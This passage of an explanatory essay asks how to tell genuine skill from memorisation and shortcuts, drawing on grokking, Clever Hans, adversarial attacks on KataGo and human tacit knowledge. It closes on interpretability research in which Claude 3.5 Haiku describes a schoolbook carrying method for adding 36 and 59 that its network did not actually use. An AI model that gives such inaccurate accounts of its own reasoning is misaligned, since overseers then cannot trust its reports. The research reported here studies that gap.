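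Block wanted to show that intelligence can't just be a capacity to behave sensibly, and for that the machine only had to be possible in principle. Nobody could build it, because with 1,000 sensible remarks available at each of 20 turns, the list would contain 10⁶⁰ conversations, and the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Block's argument implies that an examiner can't rule out such a list from good answers alone. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber replied in 2007 that the examiner can rule it out if the machine is far too small to hold the list, since its good answers must then come from something else.

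AlphaGo's policy network cannot be a list of every legal Go position with a good move for each, because there are about 10¹⁷⁰ such positions and the network has only a few million weights. But a noughts and crosses program could easily store every possible game, and nobody could tell from its moves alone whether it was looking them up.

### A network that memorised and then generalised

Adding two numbers on a clock is also a small enough task to memorise. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on a random 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. Going by its layer sizes, the network had more than 200,000 weights, ample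 room to store 3,830 answers.

At first the network memorised the training pairs. Its accuracy on them soon reached 100 per cent, while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Both scores hardly changed until, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues examined the network's weights and worked out the method it had learned. The method is easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock. To add 9 and 5, the hand starts at the top and turns 270 degrees for the 9, then 150 degrees for the 5. The total is 420 degrees, or one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the hand points to 2. To find the answer without reading the numerals, the hand is turned back from there by the angle of each candidate answer, to see how close it comes to the top. The cosine of the remaining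 angle measures the closeness. It is 1 for the candidate 2, about 0.87 for 3, and −1 for 8, which leaves the hand pointing straight down.

The network does the same with numbers in place of a hand. For inputs *a* and *b*, its first layer produces the sine and cosine of the angles *wa* and *wb*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that sets how far the hand moves for each unit. The middle of the network combines these values:

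cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

The last layers then turn the hand back by each candidate *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)

This is largest when *c* is the correct remainder. One slow hand would not separate the candidates well, because with *k* = 1 the right answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.998. The network used five hands, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2.

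The researchers tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's outputs. When they removed any one of the five frequencies, the network's error rose sharply, and when they removed all five, it did no better than guessing. When they kept only the five, its error fell by 70 per cent.

They could then measure how much the network relied on the clock method at each stage of training. For the first 1,400 passes, removing the five frequencies made little difference on the training pairs, because the network was still using stored answers. From then until about pass 9,400, removing them did more and more harm, although the ordinary scores stayed flat. The stored answers faded over the next few thousand passes, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply. Training also shrank every weight slightly at each step, and the clock method needs smaller weights than storing answers. Without this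 shrinking or something like it, the network never generalised.

The training score was 100 per cent at both pass 2,000 and pass 20,000, so the researchers could not use it to tell stored answers from a general method. They could do so by testing the network on unseen pairs. But at pass 9,000 that test gave no sign that the network had already formed most of a method that would soon work on all the unseen pairs. The researchers learned this only by examining the network's internal workings.

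This was a tiny network doing one simple task, and analysing it took a lot of manual work. The 2025 paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* notes that changing the training settings has led networks to learn different mechanisms for addition.

Researchers found it harder to explain how networks multiply on such a clock. When they looked for waves in these networks, they found every frequency at once and no clear method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to how they analysed the networks. On a clock with a prime number of hours, every number except 0 is a power of one well-chosen base, which can be 3 when there are 113 hours. Since 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, so multiplying them only requires adding the exponents 2 and 3. Once the researchers analysed the numbers by their exponents, the network's weights showed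 much the same simple pattern as in addition. Failing to find an orderly method in a network is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

### Clever Hans and the copyright tag

Testing on unseen cases reveals memorised answers, but not reliance on a clue that the unseen cases also contain. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse called Hans that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A committee investigated in 1904 and found no deliberate trickery. Hans could answer questions he had never heard before, even when strangers asked them and von Osten was away.

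The psychologist Oskar Pfungst published the explanation in 1907. In his tests, Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer and almost always wrong when the questioner did not. Hans also did badly when wearing large blinkers. Pfungst noticed that questioners leaned forward a little to watch the hoof and straightened slightly when the count was right. He could start the tapping and stop it at any number by making these movements on purpose.

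Hans could not do arithmetic, but he was very good at reading people. The questioner's posture was a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training or test cases but has nothing to do with the task. More questions of the usual kind would never have revealed the shortcut, because the people asking them knew the answers.

Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described a similar case in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors* (2019). They studied a program that recognised objects in photographs, and computed how much each part of a picture contributed to the program's output. For many pictures of horses, the important part was a copyright tag in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. When they removed the tag, the program no longer classified the picture as a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the program output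 "horse". The standard test had not revealed this because the test photographs came from the same collection and carried the same tags.

This program was of an older type than today's deep networks, and a deep network that the researchers also examined responded mainly to the horse and rider. The case shows that a program can score well on unseen pictures while relying on such clues, but it does not show that networks generally do so.

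### A superhuman player with a blind spot

KataGo is a freely available Go program that learned mostly by playing against itself, and it is far stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the weights.

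The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. The researchers blocked that trick and trained a second attacker, which led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched deeply enough to be much stronger than any human. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched so deeply that a single move would take more than an hour on a good home computer.

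The attacker plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it, so KataGo was losing because of a particular weakness. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. A member of the research team who plays Go well learned the method from the game records. Without a computer's help, he beat a KataGo program on a public server in more than 90 per cent of games, and he also won after giving it a head start of nine stones.

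A ring of stones is a legal position in Go, and beginners can learn to defend one, so by the definition KataGo's skill has a gap. But neither luck nor stored answers can explain why it beats professionals, and nobody has found a shortcut that would account for its strength in ordinary games. It seems fairest to say that KataGo has real skill in the positions strong players usually reach, but not in every legal position.

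Attempts to fix this weakness have mostly taught KataGo to handle the rings it was trained on. In December 2022 its developers set 0.08 per cent of its practice games to start from ring positions. The old attacker won none of 50 games against one of the resulting versions. After further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same version, even though KataGo was now searching more deeply.

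*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested more thorough repairs. By May 2024 KataGo had practised on many more ring positions, but a new attacker still beat it in 56 per cent of games, at a search setting 16 times deeper than in the 97.3 per cent result. The researchers then trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. At the same search setting, the last attacker beat the last defender in 42 per cent of games. People find the various rings much alike and about equally easy to defend, but a defence that the program learned on one kind often failed on the next.

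KataGo's developer had suggested that because its network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, it had learned a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule failed on large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of the best humans, but an attacker still beat it with rings of stones in 78 per cent of games. The type of network is therefore probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds such positions.

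More recently, in July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul, but with a two-stone handicap in his favour. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes it as the first official series that a human has won against KataGo under those conditions. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts the handicap at roughly 18 points. Shin lost the first game and won the others by 4.5 and 11.5 points, both less than the handicap. He had said beforehand that a human cannot currently win an even game, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

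The newspapers describe patient territorial play and a well-timed attack in the second game, not a ring. Luck could also have played a large part over only three games. Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026) reports that Shin had put his chance of beating KataGo at about 10 per cent. If he meant each game, his chance of winning at least two of the three was about 3 per cent, so he probably underestimated himself. Even so, he said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. The match gives a rough idea of how far ahead KataGo is, but it is little evidence of whether KataGo's skill has other gaps.

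### Predicting orbits without gravity

KataGo fails on some positions within its own task, but a network can also do its own task almost perfectly and still fail on a closely related one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the planets' positions in solar systems it had not seen with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be exact).

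Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further to predict this force. If it had already been using something like Newton's law, it should have learned the new task easily. They then searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three left out distance. The researchers found the correct law every time with a comparison model that was given the masses, velocities and positions directly.

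The test is somewhat harsh because the formula includes the planet's mass, and a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the positions alone contain little information about it. That may excuse some of the errors about mass, but it is harder to excuse a law of gravity that omits distance.

Whether the network has a genuine skill depends on the task. It could predict orbits in new solar systems, much as Kepler could predict orbits before Newton explained them. But it did not learn mechanics, and anyone who inferred from its near-perfect predictions that it had learned the law of gravity would have been wrong. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with networks trained on legal moves in the board game Othello. When they trained such a network further to reproduce the board, the boards it produced were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real ones, so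 it had kept the information its original task required.

### The same picture from different insides

Vafa and his colleagues exposed the difference with a new task. On the original task, two networks may be impossible to tell apart. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour. The picture shows a network's output for every possible input, so one can see at a glance that the two networks' behaviour matches.

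The first network came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the second by the usual method of small corrections until it produced the same skull. They then drew each unit's output as a picture. The units in the bred network built up the skull from orderly parts, while in the trained network the units that drew a single feature were scattered, unconnected and mixed up with those for other features. Changing weights tended to vary the skull in meaningful ways in the bred network, but far less so in the trained one.

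Both networks draw this skull equally well, but the orderly one has an advantage in drawing related skulls, which no test of the original outputs could reveal. Kumar and colleagues think that large models may be similarly disordered inside, and that this could limit how well they handle unfamiliar material. This is only a hypothesis for now, because theirs is a position paper and its evidence comes from very small networks that each draw one picture.

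### Explaining without applying

An examiner can also ask a language model to explain a concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models could use the concepts they explained correctly, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. But when a model had defined a concept correctly, it still got about 28 per cent of yes-or-no questions about examples wrong, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It also failed about 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce or edit an example.

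GPT-4o once correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then correctly judged that they did not rhyme. This combination would be bizarre in a person. Someone who wrongly thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, and a teacher can detect it with a few questions. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because human misunderstandings follow such patterns. An examiner who gives the same questions to a language model assumes that its mistakes follow the same patterns.

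The models in the study are now old, so its failure rates should not be applied to current ones. The researchers also argued from examples, rather than a measured human score, that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes. But the models did behave like Ryle's weak chess player, who could recite every maxim and still played badly. The result makes a good account poor evidence of skill. It does not refute the premise that genuine skill requires an account, since an account might be necessary without being sufficient.

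### Two conditions for trusting intuition

These cases don't show when to expect training to produce real skill. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about human intuition, reached a joint answer that carries over quite well to networks. Kahneman had studied how often confident experts are wrong, and Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who make good decisions without being able to say how. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the person must have had a long chance to learn those cues, with feedback. A chess player meets both conditions, while someone who picks individual shares meets at best the second. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

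Go satisfies the first condition because its rules never change and every game has a definite result. KataGo met the second condition for most of Go, since it received feedback on millions of games. But its opponents were copies of itself, and it got almost no feedback on large rings. Its 99 per cent estimates in lost positions also fit Kahneman and Klein's finding that confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

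Feedback can be plentiful and still misleading. One doctor believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by hand without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A bank that trains a network on its past loans has a milder version of the problem, because it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

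The conditions need two adjustments for networks. First, Kahneman and Klein note that statistical rules can use weak regularities that people miss, so a network with enough data may do well in an environment too irregular for human intuition. Second, neither condition rules out shortcuts. The program learned to use the copyright tag because the tag was a regular cue and training gave feedback on every picture. It is therefore also necessary to check whether the regularity belongs to the task or only to the collected cases.

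### What one can learn without looking inside

Behavioural tests alone can do much to separate real skill from its imitations. Repeated trials rule out luck, and unseen cases rule out memorised answers if there are far more possible cases than the system could store. Testers who suspect a particular shortcut can break its connection with the right answer, as Pfungst did by finding questioners who did not know the answer. If a task is as small as adding on a 113-hour clock, a computer can check all 12,769 answers and establish that the network always succeeds, even if nobody knows its method.

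Larger tasks are harder to test because somebody must think of the right test. Go players used KataGo for years without discovering its problem with rings of stones. An automatic search for failures found it without anyone examining the network's weights. But a search that finds nothing may just not have run for long enough, as happened with the versions of KataGo that withstood the old attacker and then lost to a new one.

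A mechanistic explanation adds a reason to expect success or failure on untried cases. Anyone who follows the clock method can see why it works for every pair of numbers, including pairs the network was never given. Examining the inside of a network can also suggest what to test. Lapuschkin and his colleagues had little reason to paste a copyright tag onto a picture of a car until their analysis pointed to the corner of the picture. But the evidence is never purely internal. They still had to change the picture and check the output, and more than one description of the steps may fit the same network.

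Such an explanation would be especially useful for KataGo. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on a ring with its activity on a nearly identical position where one stone broke the ring. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, then differed strongly in a few places in the 26th. Practice on ring positions had altered the network in the same places. These findings locate part of the problem but don't explain how the network evaluates whether a ring is safe. If KataGo's developers understood its method, they could check whether a repair had corrected it or had only added to the kinds of ring that KataGo can handle.

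## How much human experts can say about their own skill

KataGo cannot put into words how it judges a ring of stones. An old Chinese story suggests that even people, who have language, cannot always explain a craft they have mastered.

### The wheelwright and the cyclist

In the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic begun in about the fourth century BC, a wheelwright named Bian sees Duke Huan reading the words of dead sages and tells him that he is reading their dregs. The duke orders him to justify this or die. Bian answers that his chisel slides if he strikes it too gently and sticks if he strikes it too hard. He can feel the right force in his hand, but he can't put it into words. He can't teach it to his son either, so at seventy he is still making wheels.

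Bian explains more than he admits, because he describes two faults and how to notice each. A learner could use that, but would still need practice to find out how hard to strike.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the name "tacit knowledge" to knowledge that people show in what they do but cannot put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell", giving the example that people can pick out a friend's face among thousands without being able to say how. He added that witnesses could convey much of a face to the police by choosing from a large collection of pictured noses and mouths, so what people can tell depends partly on how others ask them.

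Polanyi used cycling as an example in 1958. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebars to the left, and the curve of the path pushes the bicycle upright again. For a given angle of lean, the curvature needed is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed a quarter of the curvature is enough. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and a beginner who learned the formula would still fall off. But Polanyi could write the formula down, so knowledge that is tacit for the cyclist can still be put into words by someone else.

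### From rules to direct response

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, thought that experts cannot state their rules because they no longer use any. In 1986 they proposed that people acquire a skill in five stages, from novice to expert. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) describes how a chess player progresses. Beginners apply rules about features that anyone can identify, such as the number of pieces on each side. With experience, they notice things that depend on context, such as a weakness on the king's side. Later, they see a whole position as one in which to attack or defend. For the master, the right move simply comes to mind. Masters can still recall and follow the old rules, but they play haltingly when they do.

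Dreyfus and Dreyfus compared the expert's brain to a trained neural network. In both, past cases have changed the connections so that a new situation directly produces a response. They doubted that anyone could describe the result in more abstract terms than the connections themselves. But they noted that two networks trained on the same cases may disagree completely about new ones, while human experts with quite different experiences usually agree. They suggested that experts agree because they had similar lessons as beginners, which had a lasting effect on how they learned from experience, and they expected that a network would need a similar start to become an expert. AlphaZero, which had no such lessons, later became stronger at chess than any human, so networks don't need them in chess, though the suggestion could still be right about people.

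The brothers relied mainly on what expertise feels like and on the failure of programs built from experts' rules. They accepted that the older view, that experts apply a theory unconsciously, was "not provably mistaken". An answer that comes to mind at once may still have taken several steps to produce. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) gives the example of reading, where most people feel they recognise whole words at a glance. In experiments in the 1980s, Guy Van Orden asked readers questions such as "Is it a flower?" and then showed them a word. They often accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose", apparently because they had turned the letters into sounds without noticing.

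Horsey also tells of some bird-watchers who saw a wading bird in the distance and could not identify it by its general look, as they normally could in an instant. A crowd gathered to see what seemed to be a rare bird. When it came closer, they saw that it was a very common bird that had lost its tail. Their impression of the whole bird had depended on the tail more than they realised.

### Chicken sexing

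Chicken sexing is philosophers' standard example of a skill that experts cannot put into words. Egg producers want to separate the females from the males immediately after hatching, when the chicks look alike. A professional sexer opens a chick's vent, looks inside for about half a second, and puts the chick in the male or female tray. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98 per cent right. Horsey quotes a sexer as saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel", and explains that such remarks interest philosophers because they suggest knowledge without any justification.

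In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), the psychologists Biederman and Shiffrar studied what chick sexers know. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in each of 18 pictures. He circled a bump about the size of a pinhead, which sexers call the bead. When the psychologists compared the circled areas, they found that the bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. Some sexers already called male beads "round" and female ones "pointy". Carlson agreed with the rule when he saw a sketch of it.

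Biederman and Shiffrar put the rule on a sheet that took about a minute to read, and tested it on students and university staff who knew nothing about chicks. These novices classified 60.5 per cent of the pictures correctly before reading the sheet and 84 per cent afterwards. A second group, who sorted the pictures twice without the sheet, got slightly worse. Five professionals with an average of 24 years' experience scored 72 per cent. The novices' mistakes also became more like the professionals', with the correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture rising from 0.21 to 0.82.

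After a minute's reading, the novices still could not have done a chicken sexer's job. The pictures came from a study of rare and difficult types, and no professional in the experiment remembered seeing such pictures before. On a live chick, professionals can press and release the bead to make its shape clearer. In one photograph, a hollow bead looked like a bulging one, and all five professionals got it wrong. When the psychologists weighted the pictures by how common each type is, the professionals scored 84 per cent and the novices 90 per cent. Both scores are well below what professionals achieve at work, where the novices would also have had trouble opening the vent.

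The rule also leaves out part of the visual skill. Chick sexers estimated that they reached 95 per cent accuracy in about two and a half months but needed years to learn all the rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar think sexers recognise the rare types by their resemblance to earlier cases, which no one-page rule covers. Dreyfus and Dreyfus may be right about this part of the skill.

Chick sexers could say where to look, and some could roughly describe what they saw there. They had learned by sorting live chicks while an expert checked their choices, and none recalled a simple diagram. Two outsiders used a set of pictures to turn what the sexers knew into a rule that others could use. An expert's failure to explain a skill is therefore weak evidence that the skill has no explanation.

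### Where a catcher looks

The chicken sexers were roughly right in what they said about the bead, but people who catch balls well are often wrong about how they do it.

When a ball comes straight towards a catcher, the question is whether to run forwards, run backwards or stay put. Suppose that the ball starts at eye height, moves horizontally at speed *u*, and would reach the catcher's eye after time *T*. Ignoring air resistance, at time *t* it is a distance *u*(*T* − *t*) away and *gt*(*T* − *t*)/2 above eye height, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The tangent of *α*, the angle at which the catcher looks up at the ball, is the height divided by the distance:

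tan *α* = *gt*(*T* − *t*) / 2*u*(*T* − *t*) = *gt*/2*u*

So tan *α* grows at a constant rate until the catch. The angle itself rises more and more slowly, but it keeps rising even while the ball falls. If somebody throws the ball upwards at 45 degrees, the catcher looks up at 14 degrees after a quarter of the flight, at 27 degrees when the ball is at its highest, and at almost 45 degrees just before the catch.

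If the ball is going to land in front of the catcher, the upward angle of the catcher's gaze eventually starts to fall. If it is going to pass overhead, the angle rises faster and faster. Earlier studies had found that people run so as to keep the angle rising at a decreasing rate. Someone running forwards speeds up when the angle starts to fall and slows down when it starts to rise too fast. They reach the right place without having to know in advance where it is.

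Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people who considered themselves above average at ball games how they would know which way to run. Only one, a physics student who tried to work out the answer on the spot, mentioned the angle of gaze, and he was wrong about how catchers use it. Others credited experience or said they judged by the highest point of the ball's flight. The highest point can't be the right answer, because fielders start running the right way before the ball reaches it, and nothing in the angle of gaze marks when it does.

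The researchers then explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked how it would change during five kinds of throw. Their answers were up to 98 per cent accurate for the other throws but only 28 per cent accurate for a ball caught at eye level, the case that matters most for catching. Most students thought their gaze would rise and then fall with the ball. They were as confident about this as about their correct answers, and those who played for the university or their region did no better than the rest.

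Sceptics about unconscious knowledge often object that experimenters ask too vaguely, or too long after the event. To address this, Reed and colleagues told nine more students to pay attention to their gaze while catching, and had them choose from seven descriptions immediately after each throw. Film of the catch each student made closest to eye level showed the angle of their gaze rising throughout. Only one student picked the right description of that catch. Six chose "up and then remaining constant", which is close, since the rise does slow down. The other two said their gaze had dropped sharply at the last moment.

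This last experiment was small, and four of the nine students rarely played ball games. The conclusion also depends on the theory that catchers control the angle of their gaze. That theory fits their running closely, though, and anything else they might be controlling would have to change in step with the angle. Together, the three experiments are good evidence that people can use information successfully while believing something false about it. A catcher who acted on the false belief, by running so that their gaze rose and then fell, would miss the ball.

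### Looking for a better move

Catching a ball takes about a second, but a chess player can think for minutes and talk at the same time. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) recorded the eye movements of strong players. The players said they were looking for a better solution than the one they had already found, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the first solution.

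*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010) describes an experiment in which chess players looked for the shortest win in a position that contained two. One was a five-move "smothered mate", in which a knight attacks a king hemmed in by its own pieces. Every good player knows this pattern, and all the participants found it quickly. The other took only three moves but was less familiar. Half of the International Masters found it, compared with 18 per cent of the lower-ranked Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, who rank lower still.

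The researchers then moved one black bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked. All the players who had missed the three-move win now found it. They took 78 seconds on average, compared with 37 for similar players who had never seen the first version, so the old idea seems to have kept distracting them. Players of ordinary club strength tried only the altered position. The researchers compared their results with the experts' and estimated that the familiar solution had reduced the experts to the level of players about 600 rating points weaker.

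The eye-tracking experiment used new groups of Candidate Masters. Again, nobody who saw the position with two wins found the shorter one. The players said they were searching for it, and they probably were, since they had no reason to lie. But they didn't know that their first idea still controlled where they looked.

Time spent looking at a square is an imperfect measure of what a player is thinking. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave 17 experts and 17 less skilled club players a problem with a familiar, good move in one corner of the board and a better move elsewhere. Eight players in each group chose the familiar move and kept looking at that corner throughout. The nine experts who chose a better move gradually looked at the corner less, but they also returned to it in many short glances, perhaps to check how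 the better move would affect the pieces there.

Sheridan and Reingold also found that the players could report some of their thinking accurately. Most said afterwards that they had considered the familiar move first, which agreed with the eye data. The experts had looked at its corner of the board within about 0.4 seconds on average. The players in the earlier study, though, had not noticed how the familiar move affected their search.

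### Reasons for choices

People also give reasons for choices that involve no special skill, and the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that these reasons are often mistaken. They concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, and that someone who explains a choice usually relies on a general theory of what makes people choose such things.

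In one study, shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers preferred the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, almost all denied it.

Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a puzzle Norman Maier had set in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and many solved the puzzle within a minute. When he asked how they had thought of the solution, most did not mention his hint. One, a professor of psychology, said he had imagined monkeys swinging through trees.

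Psychologists use the term confabulation for a sincere but false explanation that a person has made up from what seems plausible. Nisbett and Wilson tested for it by describing the situation to outsiders. If people's explanations come from common theories about behaviour, outsiders should guess the same reasons, and they generally did. A person's self-report is evidence of inside knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

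Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested more directly whether people would explain a choice they had not made. In 2005 they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 trials they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed the swap immediately in only about 13 per cent of those trials. Otherwise they usually explained why they had preferred a face they had actually rejected. One man said he liked the earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

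The researchers called this choice blindness. On most measures, the reasons people gave for choices they hadn't made were as detailed and confident as their reasons for real ones, so neither the speaker nor a listener can rely on how an explanation sounds. But the experiment doesn't show that the reasons for the real choices were false. Some participants may have described what they liked about the face in front of them. Little depended on the choice, either, whereas a chess player would surely notice if somebody swapped the move they had just played.

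Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions is weak. They offered another explanation for the results of the stockings experiment. Shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right and tended to favour the latest one when they saw no difference. Position would then have affected the result only through the order of comparison, and a shopper who said she had chosen by quality could have been describing her comparison correctly.

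In one gambling game, players pick cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. In 1997 Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported that players began to avoid the bad decks before they could say why. When Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game in 2004 with more detailed questions, players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better. The earlier players may have known this too, but been asked questions too vague to reveal it. This objection is weaker against the ball-catching experiments, where the researchers asked about exactly the right information straight after the catch and offered the correct answer as an option.

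### When people report accurately

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed in 1980 that people can accurately report the thoughts they are attending to. Suppose a woman multiplies 36 by 24 in her head while saying her thoughts aloud. She might say "144", "720" and "864". She has these numbers in mind anyway, so she only has to say them. But if someone asks how she knew that four sixes are 24, she can say only that she remembered it. If they ask why she started with the 4, she may have to work out a reason she never considered at the time.

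Ericsson and Simon distinguished thinking aloud from explaining one's thoughts. They expected reports to be less reliable after a long task, because people forget intermediate thoughts and fill the gaps by inference. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined the results of 94 studies and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people performed, whereas asking them to explain their thoughts tended to change their performance. Even a report that doesn't affect performance could omit most of what happened in the person's mind.

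These two pairs of psychologists were closer than Hurlburt (1990) suggests in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, which treats their dispute as typical of polarised views on introspection. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and what they intend, while Ericsson and Simon accepted that people cannot observe how a remembered fact comes to mind. On either view, the multiplying woman can report the three numbers.

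More recently, Adam Morris and colleagues found that people can also have good insight into how they weigh the features of a choice. They had people make many choices between options that differed in several ways, and fitted mathematical models to estimate how much each feature had counted for each person. Compared with these estimates, people's own reports were often accurate, which counts against the strongest reading of Nisbett and Wilson. The conditions were favourable, since people could see the features and consider them one by one. A chicken sexer, by contrast, has half a second to decide and may never have separated the features.

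### What experts can and cannot report

Experts can generally report the parts of a skill that they attend to. Chess masters can say what they are trying to achieve, which moves they considered, and why they rejected one. Their reasons can be right even if they cannot say how a move occurred to them. Chicken sexers can point to the bead, and the wheelwright can describe a blow that is too hard.

Experts are much less able to report what happens before something gets their attention, or how they control a fast movement. The chess master doesn't know what made one move come to mind before the others, and the catcher doesn't know how a rising gaze turns into a change of speed. When asked, people tend to give a theory, like the students who thought their gaze must follow the ball down. Experience can make this worse. In Reed and colleagues' last experiment, the better players were more confident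 in their answers but no more accurate.

Practice changes which parts of a skill people can describe, because experts no longer attend to steps that beginners have to think about. In 2001 Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr asked experienced golfers and novices to describe how to putt, and then to describe the putt they had just made. The experienced golfers gave fuller general instructions than the novices but remembered less about their own last putt. When they used an oddly bent and weighted putter, the experienced golfers had to pay attention to the stroke again, and they remembered much more of it.

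## Whether a language model can explain its own skill

AlphaGo produced only moves, so nobody could ask it for its reasons. A language model, the learned system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer if someone asks how it solved a problem. The answer usually sounds like a competent person's explanation, which makes it hard to tell whether it is true.

A language model takes in a text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of human-written text, and then train it further to favour the replies they want. When a user asks the model how it got an answer, it produces the explanation the same way, by predicting tokens.

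A language model learns from text in which many people explain how they do sums or choose chess moves. It can therefore learn to explain addition as people do, even if it adds in some other way. Its explanation could still reflect the actual process, because the model computes every reply from its internal activity. Some of that activity could carry information about how it reached the answer it is explaining, but only experiments can show whether it does.

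### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested this at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it said it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the network had used a different one.

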